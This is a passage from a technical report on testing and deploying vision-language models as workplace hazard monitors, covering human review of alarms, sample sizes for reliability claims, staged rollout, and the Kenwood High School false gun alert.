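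One research group ran experiments of the same design on two tasks, and the AI was 73% accurate at both. People classifying images of birds were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. People detecting fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

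In over 95% of the human–AI systems in the analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as a reviewer would. Neither explanations nor confidence scores from the AI made a significant difference. Showing a reviewer the VLM's reason for an alarm may help them find the relevant part of the image, but a site shouldn't assume it will improve their verdict.

The results varied greatly between experiments, which predate current VLMs, and few of the tasks resembled watching for rare hazards. On TouchSafeBench, the human expert outscored every model, so for collisions a reviewer might belong to the favourable group. That could change as models improve, and a tired reviewer on a night shift may do worse than an expert tested on balanced clips. A site should test the reviewer, the monitor and the combination on the same clips, and repeat the test when it changes the model.

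People and AI work best together when they make different mistakes. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined people and AI were significantly more accurate than either alone, because their different errors tended to cancel out. This supports having a person watch independently of the model. However, a written case gives the doctor and the AI the same complete description, whereas a hazard on camera may be invisible to both the person and the model.

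### What a reviewer can contribute

A reviewer can use information that isn't in the image. They may know that someone who looks injured is taking part in a first-aid drill, or that a machine with an open guard is locked off for maintenance. They can also call someone in the aisle to check.

People may also choose a better response than VLMs do. *Cross-Cultural Safety Judgments in Child Environments* (Anemeta and Rzepka, 2025) compared how people and VLMs identified dangers to children in 16 photographs of homes and schools, and what they recommended doing. Both recognised obvious dangers such as scissors, but people more often recommended dealing with the danger directly. For example, 64% of Polish-speaking participants' recommendations were to remove the object, compared with 55% of the VLMs', which tended to recommend supervision instead. The sample of images was small, and some of the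 advice to supervise may have been sensible. In a warehouse, though, closing the walkway and restacking a leaning pallet is much more useful than watching it.

The reviewer also needs the authority to act. Someone who can stop a forklift, close an aisle or call an ambulance can respond as soon as they confirm an alarm. If the reviewer must first persuade a supervisor, the site should include that delay when it works out how early warnings need to come.

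The easiest way for a reviewer to help is by rejecting obvious errors. A person can usually dismiss an alarm about a fire on a television screen in a few seconds. Many false alarms also come from the same scene, such as a forklift parked in one place for an hour. If the 576 false alarms came from 60 scenes and the software showed the reviewer each scene once, reviewing them would take 20 minutes a day instead of 3.2 hours. If the reviewer still passed 5% of the scenes, three false alarms a day would remain, well within the warehouse's limit. But dismissing a scene mustn't silence the camera for the rest of the day. The monitor should show the scene again if the forklift moves or a person appears.

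### Making review work

#### Time, workload and context

The lead time has to cover any wait in the queue, the review and the response. For the leaning pallet, a 20-second review and a two-minute walk to the aisle take 2 minutes and 20 seconds. If the alarm is last in a queue of 30, the total rises to 12 minutes. The software should therefore put urgent hazards first, and the site should decide what happens if nobody reviews an alarm in time. For example, an unreviewed alarm about the pallet could go straight to the supervisor.

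Reducing the number of alarms saves time and makes real hazards less rare among those that remain. In the 60-scene example, true alarms make up about 3% of what the reviewer sees, ten times the original share. The reviewer shouldn't also have to manage deliveries or answer the phone, because competing tasks encourage complacency.

The reviewer's clip should show what happened before the alarm and, where possible, a second view. A reviewer who sees only three seconds of a worker on the floor may not be able to tell whether the worker collapsed or knelt to read a label. Ten seconds of earlier footage might show the fall. The TouchSafeBench results suggest that monitors can't use extra cameras well, but the cameras may still be worth adding for the reviewer. The reviewer should also be able to open the live feed, because the danger may have changed since the clip ended.

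#### Planted test alarms

Airport security offers a model for keeping reviewers alert. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes Threat Image Projection, a system that inserts a false image of a weapon or explosive into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. When the screener reports it, the system immediately reveals that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take further training.

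Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among similar shapes. Only 10% of the 250 ordinary searches contained a T. In another block, the researchers added 50 searches with feedback, either mixed among the ordinary ones or grouped in the middle. Both methods increased the share of targets students found in the ordinary searches, and false alarms remained below 2.2%.

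Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a similar benefit for airport screeners. In an experiment, screeners searched five sets of bags, and banned items were common only in the fourth. They found a larger share of the items in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, where the items were rare again.

Planted targets have to resemble the real ones. When Becker and colleagues had people search for both Ts and Os, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the planted searches. Eye tracking showed that people looked more readily at shapes similar to the planted target but didn't inspect more items overall. A warehouse that planted only clips of workers without vests would therefore do little to help its reviewers notice a trapped worker. The planted clips should cover every serious hazard on the warehouse's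 list, with different cameras, lighting and positions.

The number of test alarms also matters. A further experiment suggested that planted targets help by making targets seem more common, not through feedback alone. In the first experiment with mixed-in tests, 25% of all searches contained a target, counting the planted ones. With 576 false alarms a day, the warehouse would need about 190 test alarms a day to reach the same share, adding more than an hour of work. If repeated scenes were grouped into 60 cases, about 20 test alarms would be enough.

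Wolfe's team tried seven remedies for the low-prevalence effect, including slower responses and two people searching together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection of rare targets, and that they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not detect more cancers than having two people screen each case.

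A second reviewer is therefore an alternative for the most serious hazards. If either reviewer could confirm an alarm, and each independently confirmed 90% of true alarms and 5% of false ones, the warehouse's overall recall would rise from 81% to 89%. However, false alarms would rise from 29 to 56 a day, and review time would double. Becker and colleagues note that studies disagree on whether a second person reduces the low-prevalence effect. Two reviewers who see the same poor clip may well also make the same mistake.

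Test alarms must look identical to real ones until the reviewer has responded. If the reviewer confirms a test, the software should intercept the confirmation so that it doesn't stop a forklift or dispatch a supervisor. With 20 tests a day and fewer than two real hazards, reviewers will soon learn that most convincing alarms are tests, so the site must require the same prompt response to all of them. The test results give the site an ongoing measure of the share of true alarms that each reviewer confirms. The site can multiply this by the monitor's recall to estimate the share of hazards that will get a response.

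## How much test data a reliability claim needs

A monitor that misses one hazard in ten has about a 12% chance of catching every hazard in a 20-event test. A perfect score therefore means little until the site's operators know how many independent events it is based on and how closely those events resemble the site's own hazards.

### The rule of three

If a monitor misses a share p of hazard events, and the events are independent, its chance of catching all n events in a test is (1 − p)ⁿ. A perfect score rules out any miss rate that would make this chance less than 5%. The limit is where:

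(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, a monitor that misses none of n hazard events has a miss rate below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. No misses in 30 events puts the rate below about 10%, and no misses in 300 (299, to be exact) puts it below 1%. A warehouse with two hazard events a day would need about 150 days without a miss to establish the 1% bound.

A site can allow for a few misses by planning a larger test:

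| Misses allowed | Events needed to show under 10% | Under 5% | Under 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

Larger tests are less likely to fail good monitors. A monitor with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would still fail the 299-event test 78% of the time, because a single miss is enough to fail. The site has to choose a row before it starts, because adding events whenever the result disappoints gives a poor monitor extra chances to pass.

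The same rule works for false alarms. If none occur in T hours, it puts the rate below about 3 / T per hour. The warehouse's limit of ten needless stops a day is one per 48 camera-hours, so 144 camera-hours without a needless stop would be enough to support a claim that it meets the limit. Its 20 cameras record that much in just over seven hours, but that would cover only one shift. Over a full week, the limit allows 70 needless stops, and the warehouse could claim to meet it if it counted 56 or fewer and the stops were independent.

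### Frames, events and recordings

Neighbouring frames of a video are almost identical, so a model that gets one right will probably get the next one right too. The robot recordings that Farooq and colleagues used contain 34,912 frames, but only 1,419 are unsafe, and these belong to 86 events in 25 recordings. Suppose a monitor had caught every hazard in them. The rule of three would support very different claims depending on what counts as one independent test:

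| Unit counted | Number | Upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe frames | 1,419 | 0.2% |
| Unsafe events | 86 | 3.5% |
| Recordings (if each has a hazard) | 25 | 12% |

The first limit is far too optimistic because the frames of one event share the same person, lighting and camera angle, and the events in one recording share a robot and a place. The recordings aren't fully independent either, since 15 of them come from only five indoor environments. Farooq and colleagues therefore ran their main statistical comparisons on results for whole recordings, which also kept the longest recordings from dominating the results.

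Their best result for timing was 19 actionable warnings in 86 events, or 22%. If the events were independent, the 95% interval, meaning the range of true rates reasonably consistent with this result, would run from about 15% to 32%. To allow for clustering, a site can estimate how many independent events its data are worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of events, m is the average number per recording and ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same recording. With 86 / 25 = 3.44 events per recording and a correlation of 0.3, the 86 events provide about as much information as 50 independent events, and the interval widens to 13–35%. If every event in a recording had the same outcome, they would provide only as much as 25, and the interval would be 10–41%. The formula assumes that the recordings contain similar numbers of events, and the interval would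 be wider if a few recordings contained most of them.

The 19 warnings were also the highest count among 24 configurations, and the best of many results tends to be partly luck. A site that compares several models, prompts or thresholds should use one set of events to choose between them and another to measure how well the chosen one performs.

False-alarm rates are often less certain than overall accuracy because they depend on fewer clips. On TouchSafeBench, Wang and colleagues estimate a margin of error of about 5 percentage points either way for accuracy, measured on 450 clips, and about 13 points for false alarms, measured on 50 near misses. They treat differences of less than about 20 points in false-alarm rates as inconclusive. By that standard, the gap between GPT-5.5 (77%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (64%) with on-board cameras is no reason to prefer Gemini. In a smaller test with 12 near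 misses, GPT-5.5's rate of false warnings about people ranged from 58% to 83% across three identical runs.

### Correcting for the base rate

Two-thirds of the TouchSafeBench clips show a current or imminent collision in their respective tasks. On a real site, almost no footage does. Precision in a balanced test is therefore a poor guide to precision in use, but a site can recompute it from the recall R, the false-alarm rate F and its own base rate b:

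precision = (R × b) / (R × b + F × (1 − b))

Suppose a monitor has a recall of 90%, and each of the warehouse's two daily hazards fills one of its 576,000 windows:

| False-alarm rate per window | Precision if half the clips are hazardous | Precision in the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 0.003% |
| 1% | 98.9% | 0.03% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.3% |
| 0.001% | Over 99.99% | 24% |

The last two monitors look almost identical in the balanced test, but one would raise 576 false alarms a day and the other about six. If a study reports only precision P and recall R for a test with equal numbers of safe and hazardous clips, readers can calculate the false-alarm rate as R × (1 − P) / P. For example, a precision of 80% and a recall of 90% imply a false-alarm rate of 22.5%.

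The calculation also assumes that the safe clips resemble the site's footage. A site that has measured separate false-alarm rates for look-alikes and ordinary work should weight each rate by how often that kind of footage occurs. For example, 1,000 look-alike windows a day at a 5% rate and 575,000 ordinary ones at 0.001% would give 50 + 6, or about 56 false alarms a day.

#### From videos to hours

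Converting a false-alarm rate per video into a rate per hour requires the length of each video and the time of each alarm. The 259 safe videos in *PaSBench-Video* last 41.9 seconds on average, or about three hours in all. Claude Opus 4.7 warned in 121 of them, which is about 40 alarms an hour if each flagged video counts as one alarm. Counting every warning gives about 2,100 an hour, because the model averaged 38.9 warnings per safe driving video and 14.0 per safe daily-life video. The number of separate interruptions is somewhere between these figures, depending on how many warnings belong to the same scene.

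The chance that a monitor flags a safe video also depends on the video's length, which ranges from 7 to 334 seconds. A monitor that raised one false alarm a minute at random would flag 11% of 7-second videos and over 99% of 334-second ones. Three hours of video is also too little for the warehouse's purpose. Even if the monitor raised no false alarms in that time, the test would show only that the rate was below about one an hour, while the warehouse needs one per 48 camera-hours.

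### Sources of rare events

A site can stage rare events, simulate them, generate them or find recordings of past accidents. The same monitor's measured reliability can differ from one source to another.

#### Staged hazards

Schneider, Marinov and colleagues (2025), in *OmniFall*, compared staged, generated and genuine falls using one set of labels. The staged footage came from eight older datasets, in which healthy volunteers fell in controlled settings. The genuine falls came from 818 videos of accidents. The table gives F1 scores for recognising a fall for two VLMs without extra training:

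| Footage | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Staged: CaucaFall | 86% | 78% |
| Staged: CMDFall | 65% | 82% |
| Staged: UP-Fall | 27% | 69% |
| Staged: Le2i | 16% | 39% |
| Staged: EDF | 0% | 35% |
| Genuine accidents | 68% | 68% |

A buyer would have expected too much of Qwen after testing it on CaucaFall and rejected it after testing it on EDF. Some of the spread in F1 scores is chance, since EDF has only ten videos. F1 also depends on how common falls are in each dataset.

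Small models trained on staged falls more consistently scored lower on genuine accidents. One trained on Le2i scored 100% on new clips from the same dataset and 59% on genuine accidents. Another, trained on UP-Fall, dropped from 73% to 17%. A vendor's score on staged footage is therefore weak evidence of performance on genuine accidents if the vendor trained the monitor on similar footage.

Staging can also leave out the important period when a person stays down. Volunteers usually get up right after a fall, so the older datasets contain little footage of this. Both VLMs tended to label people who stayed down as simply "lying", and their F1 for recognising a fallen person in the genuine accidents was only about 30%. A warehouse that stages a collapse should keep the person on the floor for several minutes.

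Staging hazards in a site's own aisles, with its own cameras, removes many of the differences that affected these comparisons. It can't remove them all, because people who know they are acting may move differently from people who are distracted or hurt.

#### Simulation and generated video

A simulator can produce thousands of collisions without hurting anyone. The ACCIDENT challenge tests how well such data carry over to real footage. Entrants receive 2,211 labelled simulated clips of road accidents and must find the time, place and type of collision in 2,027 real surveillance clips whose labels they can't see. *Multi-Stage VLM Pipeline for Zero-Shot Traffic Accident Understanding* (2026) identifies the difference between simulated and real footage as the main source of error when entrants use the simulated data.

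Simulation can still reveal weaknesses that persist in real footage. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 performed poorly on both simulated clips and real recordings of a robot among people. The real recordings contained no collisions, and with 50 clips per task, the accuracy was uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way. The recordings support the finding that the model misjudges distance, but they can't confirm its miss rate for collisions with walls or furniture.

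Generated video can show a wider range of people and places than a simulator. *Pistachio* (2025), a generated benchmark of unusual events, also has precise labels without laborious annotation. In OmniFall, the generated falls resembled real falls more closely than the staged ones did, partly because the generated and real falls both included many outdoor scenes. A small model trained only on generated falls reached an F1 of 64% on real accidents, compared with 61% after training on all eight staged datasets. Adding some real accidents to both kinds of training data raised the F1 to 76%.

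But generators introduce their own errors. The generator used for OmniFall tended to show people smiling as they fell, until Schneider and colleagues changed the prompts. *Video-HOCA* (2026), which tests whether models recognise physically abnormal events, warns that some differences between models may come from such artefacts. *VGenST-Bench* (2026), another generated benchmark, does not claim that a better score on its videos predicts a better score on real ones.

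Scripts can also make timing too predictable. The generated healthcare videos in *PaSBench-Video* all last 12 seconds, and their prompts put the warning signs at 4 to 8 seconds and the accident after 8. A program that always warned at 6 seconds would appear well timed on any video that followed this script.

#### Archived accidents

Recordings of past accidents show real harm, but they usually come from other sites and include only accidents that a camera had a clear view of. Schneider and colleagues chose clips in which the fall was clearly visible, so the miss rate could be higher for falls hidden behind a rack.

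Safe and hazardous clips should come from the same cameras. *Surveillance Video-Based Traffic Accident Detection Using Transformer Architecture* (2025) uses 500 accident clips from YouTube and public datasets, and 500 normal clips from live traffic cameras in Kanpur, India, and Florida. A model could separate many clips in the two sets by picture quality or location without recognising an accident.

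The time of the event within the clip also needs to vary. Saha, Mannan and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Traffic Accident Detection via a Coarse-to-Fine VLM-Tracking Pipeline*, found that Qwen3-VL-32B tended to choose the middle of the clip when it was unsure when an accident had happened. If an archive's editors centred each clip on the crash, those guesses would make the model appear better at detecting accidents than it was. Finding the time, place and type of collision remained difficult even in real footage of known accidents. Their system scored 0.504 out of 1 on the real ACCIDENT clips, compared with 0.412 for the organisers' best baseline.

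Events staged in front of the site's own cameras are the best of these sources for a claim about recall. Simulated and generated footage is more useful for finding weaknesses and for covering scenes too dangerous to stage. Archived accident footage can show whether a monitor that recognises staged hazards also recognises real ones.

### Contamination, labels and prompt wording

A model may do well on a public video because it trained on that video or a description of it. Most of the real clips in *PaSBench-Video* come from public datasets, some of them released between 2018 and 2020. The prompt instructs models not to use "dataset knowledge", but an instruction can't remove the effects of training. The ACCIDENT organisers hide the labels, so entrants can't train on the answers, but they can still tune a system using the scores from repeated submissions. A site can avoid the training problem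 by testing on its own unpublished footage, and the tuning problem by keeping the final test clips from the vendor and using them only once.

Models can also influence a test by helping to select its clips. Before people reviewed the *PaSBench-Video* candidates, Gemini 3.1 Pro and a large Qwen model had to agree that each hazard was visible and predictable. This step removed about 70% of the clips, possibly including some with hazards that these models couldn't recognise. Gemini 3.1 Pro later had the best score on the strictest measure. The researchers also removed 56 of 315 candidate safe videos, including any with a marginal sign of danger, so the false-alarm results don't cover the ambiguous scenes that a real site would have.

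Labelling errors limit what a test can prove. If each label in a 299-event test had a 1% chance of being wrong, even a perfect monitor would disagree with about three labels on average and would have only a 5% chance of matching every label. Two people should therefore label every event independently and settle disagreements before anyone sees the monitor's answers. Correcting labels only when the monitor appears to have failed would make it look more reliable than it is.

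Minor changes in wording seem to matter less. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 with three variants of their prompt, which paraphrased it, rearranged its answer letters, or asked for a single letter with no supporting details. The answers matched those from the original prompt on 83% to 92% of clips, about the same as when the researchers repeated the original prompt. Accuracy at recognising collisions was 5.8 points lower with the single-letter version, but 120 clips are too few to be sure of a difference that small. Changes to the definition of danger can have larger effects, as the tests with stricter prompts and worked examples showed earlier. The site should therefore settle on the exact prompt before the final test and repeat the test if it later changes the prompt.

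### A test plan for the warehouse

Because laser scanners control the protective stop, the VLM only has to show that it can request slowdowns, send messages and record missing vests. The warehouse could set these targets:

| Hazard | Miss rate to rule out | Staged events | Misses allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker walking towards a forklift's aisle | 5% or more | 93 | 1 |
| Pallet leaning over a walkway | 5% or more | 93 | 1 |
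| Forklift about to hit a rack | 10% or more | 61 | 2 |
| Worker without a high-visibility vest | 20% or more | 30 | 2 |

That makes 277 events. A team that staged 20 a day, each with a safe twin, would need 14 working days. Waiting for 277 natural events would take more than four months and might produce hardly any of the rarer hazards. Each leaning pallet must stay in place for about ten minutes because the alarm rule compares windows several minutes apart, but the team can set up several at once in view of different cameras. A warning that arrives too late for its planned response counts as a miss.

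The test also needs a pass mark for the safe twins. If the monitor flags no more than 4 of the 93 safe twins for the first hazard, we can be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate on such twins is below 10%.

The events should cover all 20 cameras and use different people, clothing, loads and starting times. Ninety-three takes of the same person in the same aisle would provide little more information than one. Even with this variety, results from the same camera may be correlated. If the correlation is 0.1, 93 events on 20 cameras provide about as much information as 68 independent events, and a test with one miss would rule out only miss rates above about 7%. If the warehouse needs a firm 5% limit, it should stage more events.

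For each of the first two hazards, the 93 events could include 24 in daylight, 23 under night lighting, 23 in glare and 23 with part of the view blocked. These groups can expose a serious weakness, but they are too small to support a separate reliability claim for each condition. Catching all 23 night events would show only that the miss rate at night was below about 12%. If the forklifts work mostly at night, the warehouse should stage 93 events under night lighting alone.

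For false alarms, the warehouse could use two full weeks of ordinary footage, or 6,720 camera-hours. Suppose it accepts an average of 100 needless slowdowns and ten needless messages a day. Because one parked forklift can cause many alarms on the same day, it should treat each day as one observation:

upper limit = daily average + 1.77 × standard deviation / √14

The 1.77 is the multiplier for a one-sided 95% limit from 14 days of data. If the monitor sent an average of eight needless messages a day with a standard deviation of four, the upper limit would be 9.9 and the monitor would just pass. With a standard deviation of five, the limit would be 10.4 and the monitor would fail. Two weeks can't cover every season, so the warehouse will still need evidence from live running.

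Before the test, the warehouse should write down the model version, prompt, frame rate, alarm rules, labels and pass marks. If the monitor fails and the vendor changes it, the next test should use new events. Even then, repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely. A monitor whose true miss rate was exactly 5% would have about a 5% chance of passing the 93-event test once, but about a 23% chance of passing at least one of five attempts. The warehouse should limit the number of attempts in advance and keep the results of every failed attempt.

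## Trial running, installed systems and model updates

A monitor can pass every staged test and still fail on a live site, where feeds drop out and busy people misread its messages. The warehouse should therefore give the monitor more control in stages, moving to each new stage only if evidence from the previous one supports it.

### From shadow running to automatic action

In shadow running, the monitor works on the live feeds, but its alarms only go into a log. In the advisory stage, they go to people. Only then can an alarm act on a machine. The warehouse's plan might be:

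| Stage | What an alarm does | When to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow running, four weeks or more | Creates a log entry | False alarms stay within 100 slowdowns and ten messages a day, and the site has investigated every miss it found |
| Advisory alarms, eight weeks or more | Goes to the reviewer, who can alert the supervisor | Responses arrive within each hazard's lead time, and nobody acts on a cancelled alarm |
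| Automatic slowdowns in one aisle | Slows the forklift | Needless slowdowns stay within that aisle's share of the limit, and slowing causes no new near misses |
| Automatic slowdowns everywhere | Slows the forklift | The laser scanners keep the protective stop permanently |

The durations are a matter of judgement. Four weeks would include about 56 real hazard events, which is too few to prove much about reliability but enough to expose a common failure that the staged tests did not cover.

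Shadow running is acceptable only if the site is safe enough without the monitor. Anyone who finds a leaning pallet in the log should report it immediately, even though this slightly interferes with the trial.

A trial can prevent a bad launch. Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania was one of several schools helping to train Wi-AI, a weapons detector that uses Wi-Fi signals instead of cameras. According to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026), the school switched the detector off after it kept mistaking everyday items for guns.

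### Finding misses during shadow running

The log contains false alarms but no misses, so the site has to look for misses in footage where the monitor raised no alarm. Checking a random sample of this footage finds very few misses when hazards are rare, as the review example showed. The site can find more by dividing the footage into groups and checking a larger share of the footage from groups likely to contain a hazard.

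Suppose the monitor flags 42 hazards in four weeks, and an auditor then checks 5,600 silent windows from each of three groups. Each hazard fills one window:

| Silent footage | Windows in four weeks | Share checked | Misses found | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger score just below the threshold | 5,600 | All | 4 | 4 |
| Low score, but an object detector finds a worker near a forklift | 56,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 | 10 |
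| Everything else | About 16 million | 1 in 2,900 | 0 | Unknown |

The estimated recall is 42 / (42 + 14) = 75%, but it is very uncertain because a single missed hazard found in the sample counts as ten misses. The sample from the last group adds almost no information, because by the rule of three, finding no hazards in 5,600 windows means there could still be up to about 8,600 in the whole group. Watching all 16,800 windows at normal speed takes 14 hours, and most of that time would be better spent on the first two groups.

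Other records can reveal misses in the remaining footage. The warehouse can check whether the monitor raised an alarm at the time of every injury, near-miss report, damaged rack and protective stop. The scanners' stop records are especially useful because they don't depend on anyone deciding to file a report, but they won't reveal a missed pallet or vest.

A further method is to have people inspect the same area without seeing the monitor's alarms. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MonitorVLM-v2*, provide figures for this from a four-month live trial on ten cameras in an underground mine. The trial produced 96 confirmed violations of safety rules. The VLM alone found 64, the mine's inspectors alone found 7, and both found 25. The inspectors' 32 discoveries give a rough test of the model:

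recall ≈ found by both / found by inspectors = 25 / 32 = 78%

With so few violations, the 95% interval for the model's detection rate is wide, from about 61% to 89%. If the model found 78% of all violations, the 89 it found imply a total of about 114, so about 18 were missed by both the model and the inspectors.

This estimate assumes that the violations the inspectors noticed were no easier for the model to detect than the ones they missed. The inspectors and the model probably both caught the most obvious violations, which would make the model's true recall lower than the estimate. The inspectors also covered only 18 hours a day, so their findings can't be used to judge how well the model worked during the other six.

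### What is public about installed systems

The mine trial is the most detailed public field evidence on a VLM safety monitor, but the monitor's developers ran the trial. No independent field error rates for such a monitor appear to be public.

The mine's monitor used Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model, further trained on footage from the same mine. An object detector checked each feed once a second and forwarded only segments that contained people. The VLM then received three frames from a 3-second window and chose one of 35 safety rules or "no violation". It took less than half a second because it answered with a single token instead of a written explanation. A person had to confirm every violation before it went on record. The same design would never report the warehouse's leaning pallet if the walkway was empty, because the detector would not forward those frames to the VLM.

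Before the trial, Wu and colleagues tested the model on 732 violations and 130 safe events. They counted a violation as detected only if the model named the right rule. On that basis, the model had a precision of 88% and a recall of 75%. It also flagged 75 of the 130 safe events, a false-alarm rate of 58%. Precision was high despite these false alarms because 85% of the test events were violations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, which were not trained on the mine's footage, had recalls of 57% and 25%, respectively.

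The researchers then corrected the model's errors and retrained it in four rounds, adding 500 examples each time. Accuracy rose from 70% to 77%, and they ran the finished model in the live trial. They list seven incorrect identifications from those four months, including one type where the model confused a stationary vehicle with someone driving with the door open. They don't say how many alarms the reviewers rejected, so the trial gives no hourly false-alarm rate.

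The model found 2.78 times as many violations as the inspectors, partly because it worked longer hours. If violations were spread evenly over the day, the model would have found about 67 during the inspectors' 18 hours, roughly twice their 32. That would still be a useful gain, but the correct identifications included 18 of phone use and 12 of missing helmets, which are relatively easy to see, and the trial didn't measure whether accidents fell.

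*MonitorVLM* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier system by the same group that analysed only recorded video. The paper reports 93% precision and 90% recall under 40 mining rules. The 78% estimated from the live trial is lower, but the models, rules and footage all differ.

Public information about other systems is much thinner:

| System | Setting | Type | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
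| MonitorVLM-v2 | Mine | VLM | Developers' four-month trial |
| Hikvision's site monitors | Chemicals, power, mining, machinery | Large model that combines images with other data | Functions, without error rates |
| Waymo's VLM | Vehicles | VLM alongside other sensors | An illustration, without error rates |
| ServiceCenter Metals' pilot | Loading docks | Computer vision, type unclear | Compliance before and after |
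| Omnilert Gun Detect | Schools | Object detector | Official counts of alerts |

The construction results described earlier come from collected or edited images, so they belong with the benchmarks and not in this table.

Hikvision, a Chinese camera maker, makes a device that combines a wide lens covering 60 metres with one that zooms in on details. *一双“聪明的大眼睛” 如何盯住从产线到门店的质量？* (汪, 2026) describes how the device distinguishes types of work, such as welding or working at height, and warns of violations. The company's account shows that large-model monitors are in commercial use, but a buyer can't tell from it how many hazards the monitors miss.

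Many products sold as AI safety cameras may be older object detectors rather than VLMs. The National Safety Council, a US nonprofit, promotes computer vision more broadly in its white paper *Using Computer Vision as a Risk Mitigation Tool*. In *NSC Releases New Research on Workplace Fatality Prevention*, the council argues that employers don't yet use the technology to its full potential. EHS Today's *How Can Computer Vision and AI Help Avoid Risks?* (2026), which covers a council report, goes further and states that software can detect "dangers of all types". A buyer should ask for the recall on each type of danger, and whether the figure comes from a VLM or a detector with a fixed list.

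Some vendors and customers report safety outcomes instead of error rates. Risk & Insurance's *Workplace Safety Progress Has Stalled* describes testimony that a computer-vision pilot at ServiceCenter Metals raised compliance with a loading-dock rule on airbags from 25% to over 90% in two months, and that near misses fell to zero. If the cameras also measured compliance, some of the apparent improvement could be violations they missed. Near misses can also fall to zero by chance over a short period. The site would need a separate count by people to rule out both explanations.

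### The false gun alert at Kenwood High School

On 20 October 2025, an AI system at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a 16-year-old student holding a bag of Doritos. Police handcuffed him at gunpoint, although school staff had already cancelled the alert.

Center Maryland's *Baltimore County schools add gun detection software to 7,000 security cameras* (2023) describes the system, Omnilert's Gun Detect, as software trained to detect guns by searching images for people and the objects around them. Gun Detect is not a VLM and can't answer a written question about whether a scene is dangerous.

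Omnilert's staff review the software's alerts before forwarding them to the school district. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, reports that they forwarded this one, to which the software had allegedly given a 90% probability of a gun. The rest of the sequence comes from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025):

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
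| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police representative review it and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a "suspicious person with a weapon" |

The district's reviewers therefore reached the right decision within two minutes, 11 minutes before the principal reported the alert, which the principal had received only for information. According to the Baltimore Banner, Maryland's inspector general for education found that the principal opened a link in a text message, watched the video on a phone and enlarged the image. The cancellation came in another text message, which someone looking at the enlarged image could easily miss. The principal noticed it only after police had cleared the school grounds.

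Fifteen people received the original notification, ten of them in the police department. But *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) reports that, according to the students' complaint, the officers who responded hadn't seen the cancellation. One officer reportedly explained, "It's the Omnilert." The complaint alleges that eight officers came, several with guns drawn, and handcuffed and searched four students.

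The inspector general concluded that the position and angle of the student's hand, not the bag alone, triggered the alert. The investigation found no bias in the software. The student's grandfather, whose family is Black, disputes that finding and questions whether the principal would have reported a group of white students. Investigators could not confirm that staff had attended the original training because the district supplied no attendance records.

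In the official counts that Matthews reports, Omnilert's monitoring removed 96% of the objects that the software flagged, and fewer than 1% of the alerts it forwarded to the district required police notification. If both figures cover the same alerts, fewer than 1 in 2,500 of the original flags required police notification. The others weren't all errors, since some involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look.

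The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and train staff twice a year. The students sued in November 2026. According to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert Litigation*, the students want a court to bar the county from using such systems until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff.

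A better model might have prevented the false alert, but the failure to pass on the cancellation could happen with any monitor. A VLM's fluent explanation might even make an outdated alarm more convincing. In the warehouse, a cancellation should replace the alarm on every screen, including any video already open. People who receive alarms only for information should not be able to start a response without checking the current status. During the advisory stage, the warehouse can test this by planting an alarm, cancelling it two minutes later and checking whether anyone still acts on it.

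Omnilert also faces a lawsuit from a student injured in the January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville, who alleges that its system failed to detect the gunman's handgun before he fired. The student also claims that Omnilert didn't adequately disclose limits on camera placement, lighting, distance and how much of a weapon must be visible. No court has established these claims, but they show why a site should record where each camera can and can't detect a hazard before it relies on the monitor.

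There appears to be no detailed public account of a 2026 incident in which a VLM safety monitor raised a harmful false alarm or missed a serious hazard. This is very weak evidence that these monitors are safe, because few installed systems are publicly known and most sites have no duty to publish misses.

### When the site changes

The warehouse's test results apply to its cameras, layout and model on the day of the test, and may not hold if conditions change. A cleaner may knock a camera so that a rack blocks its view of the aisle. Winter sun may create glare, and new forklifts may look different from those in the test. The mine trial provides little evidence about seasonal effects because its cameras were underground.

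Software can detect a moved camera by comparing the positions of fixed objects, such as rack uprights, with a stored image every morning. When the site adds equipment or changes its layout, it needs to stage new events, because old recordings don't show the changes. The site should reset its alarm thresholds after such changes, and also check its false-alarm rate on new ordinary footage at least once a season.

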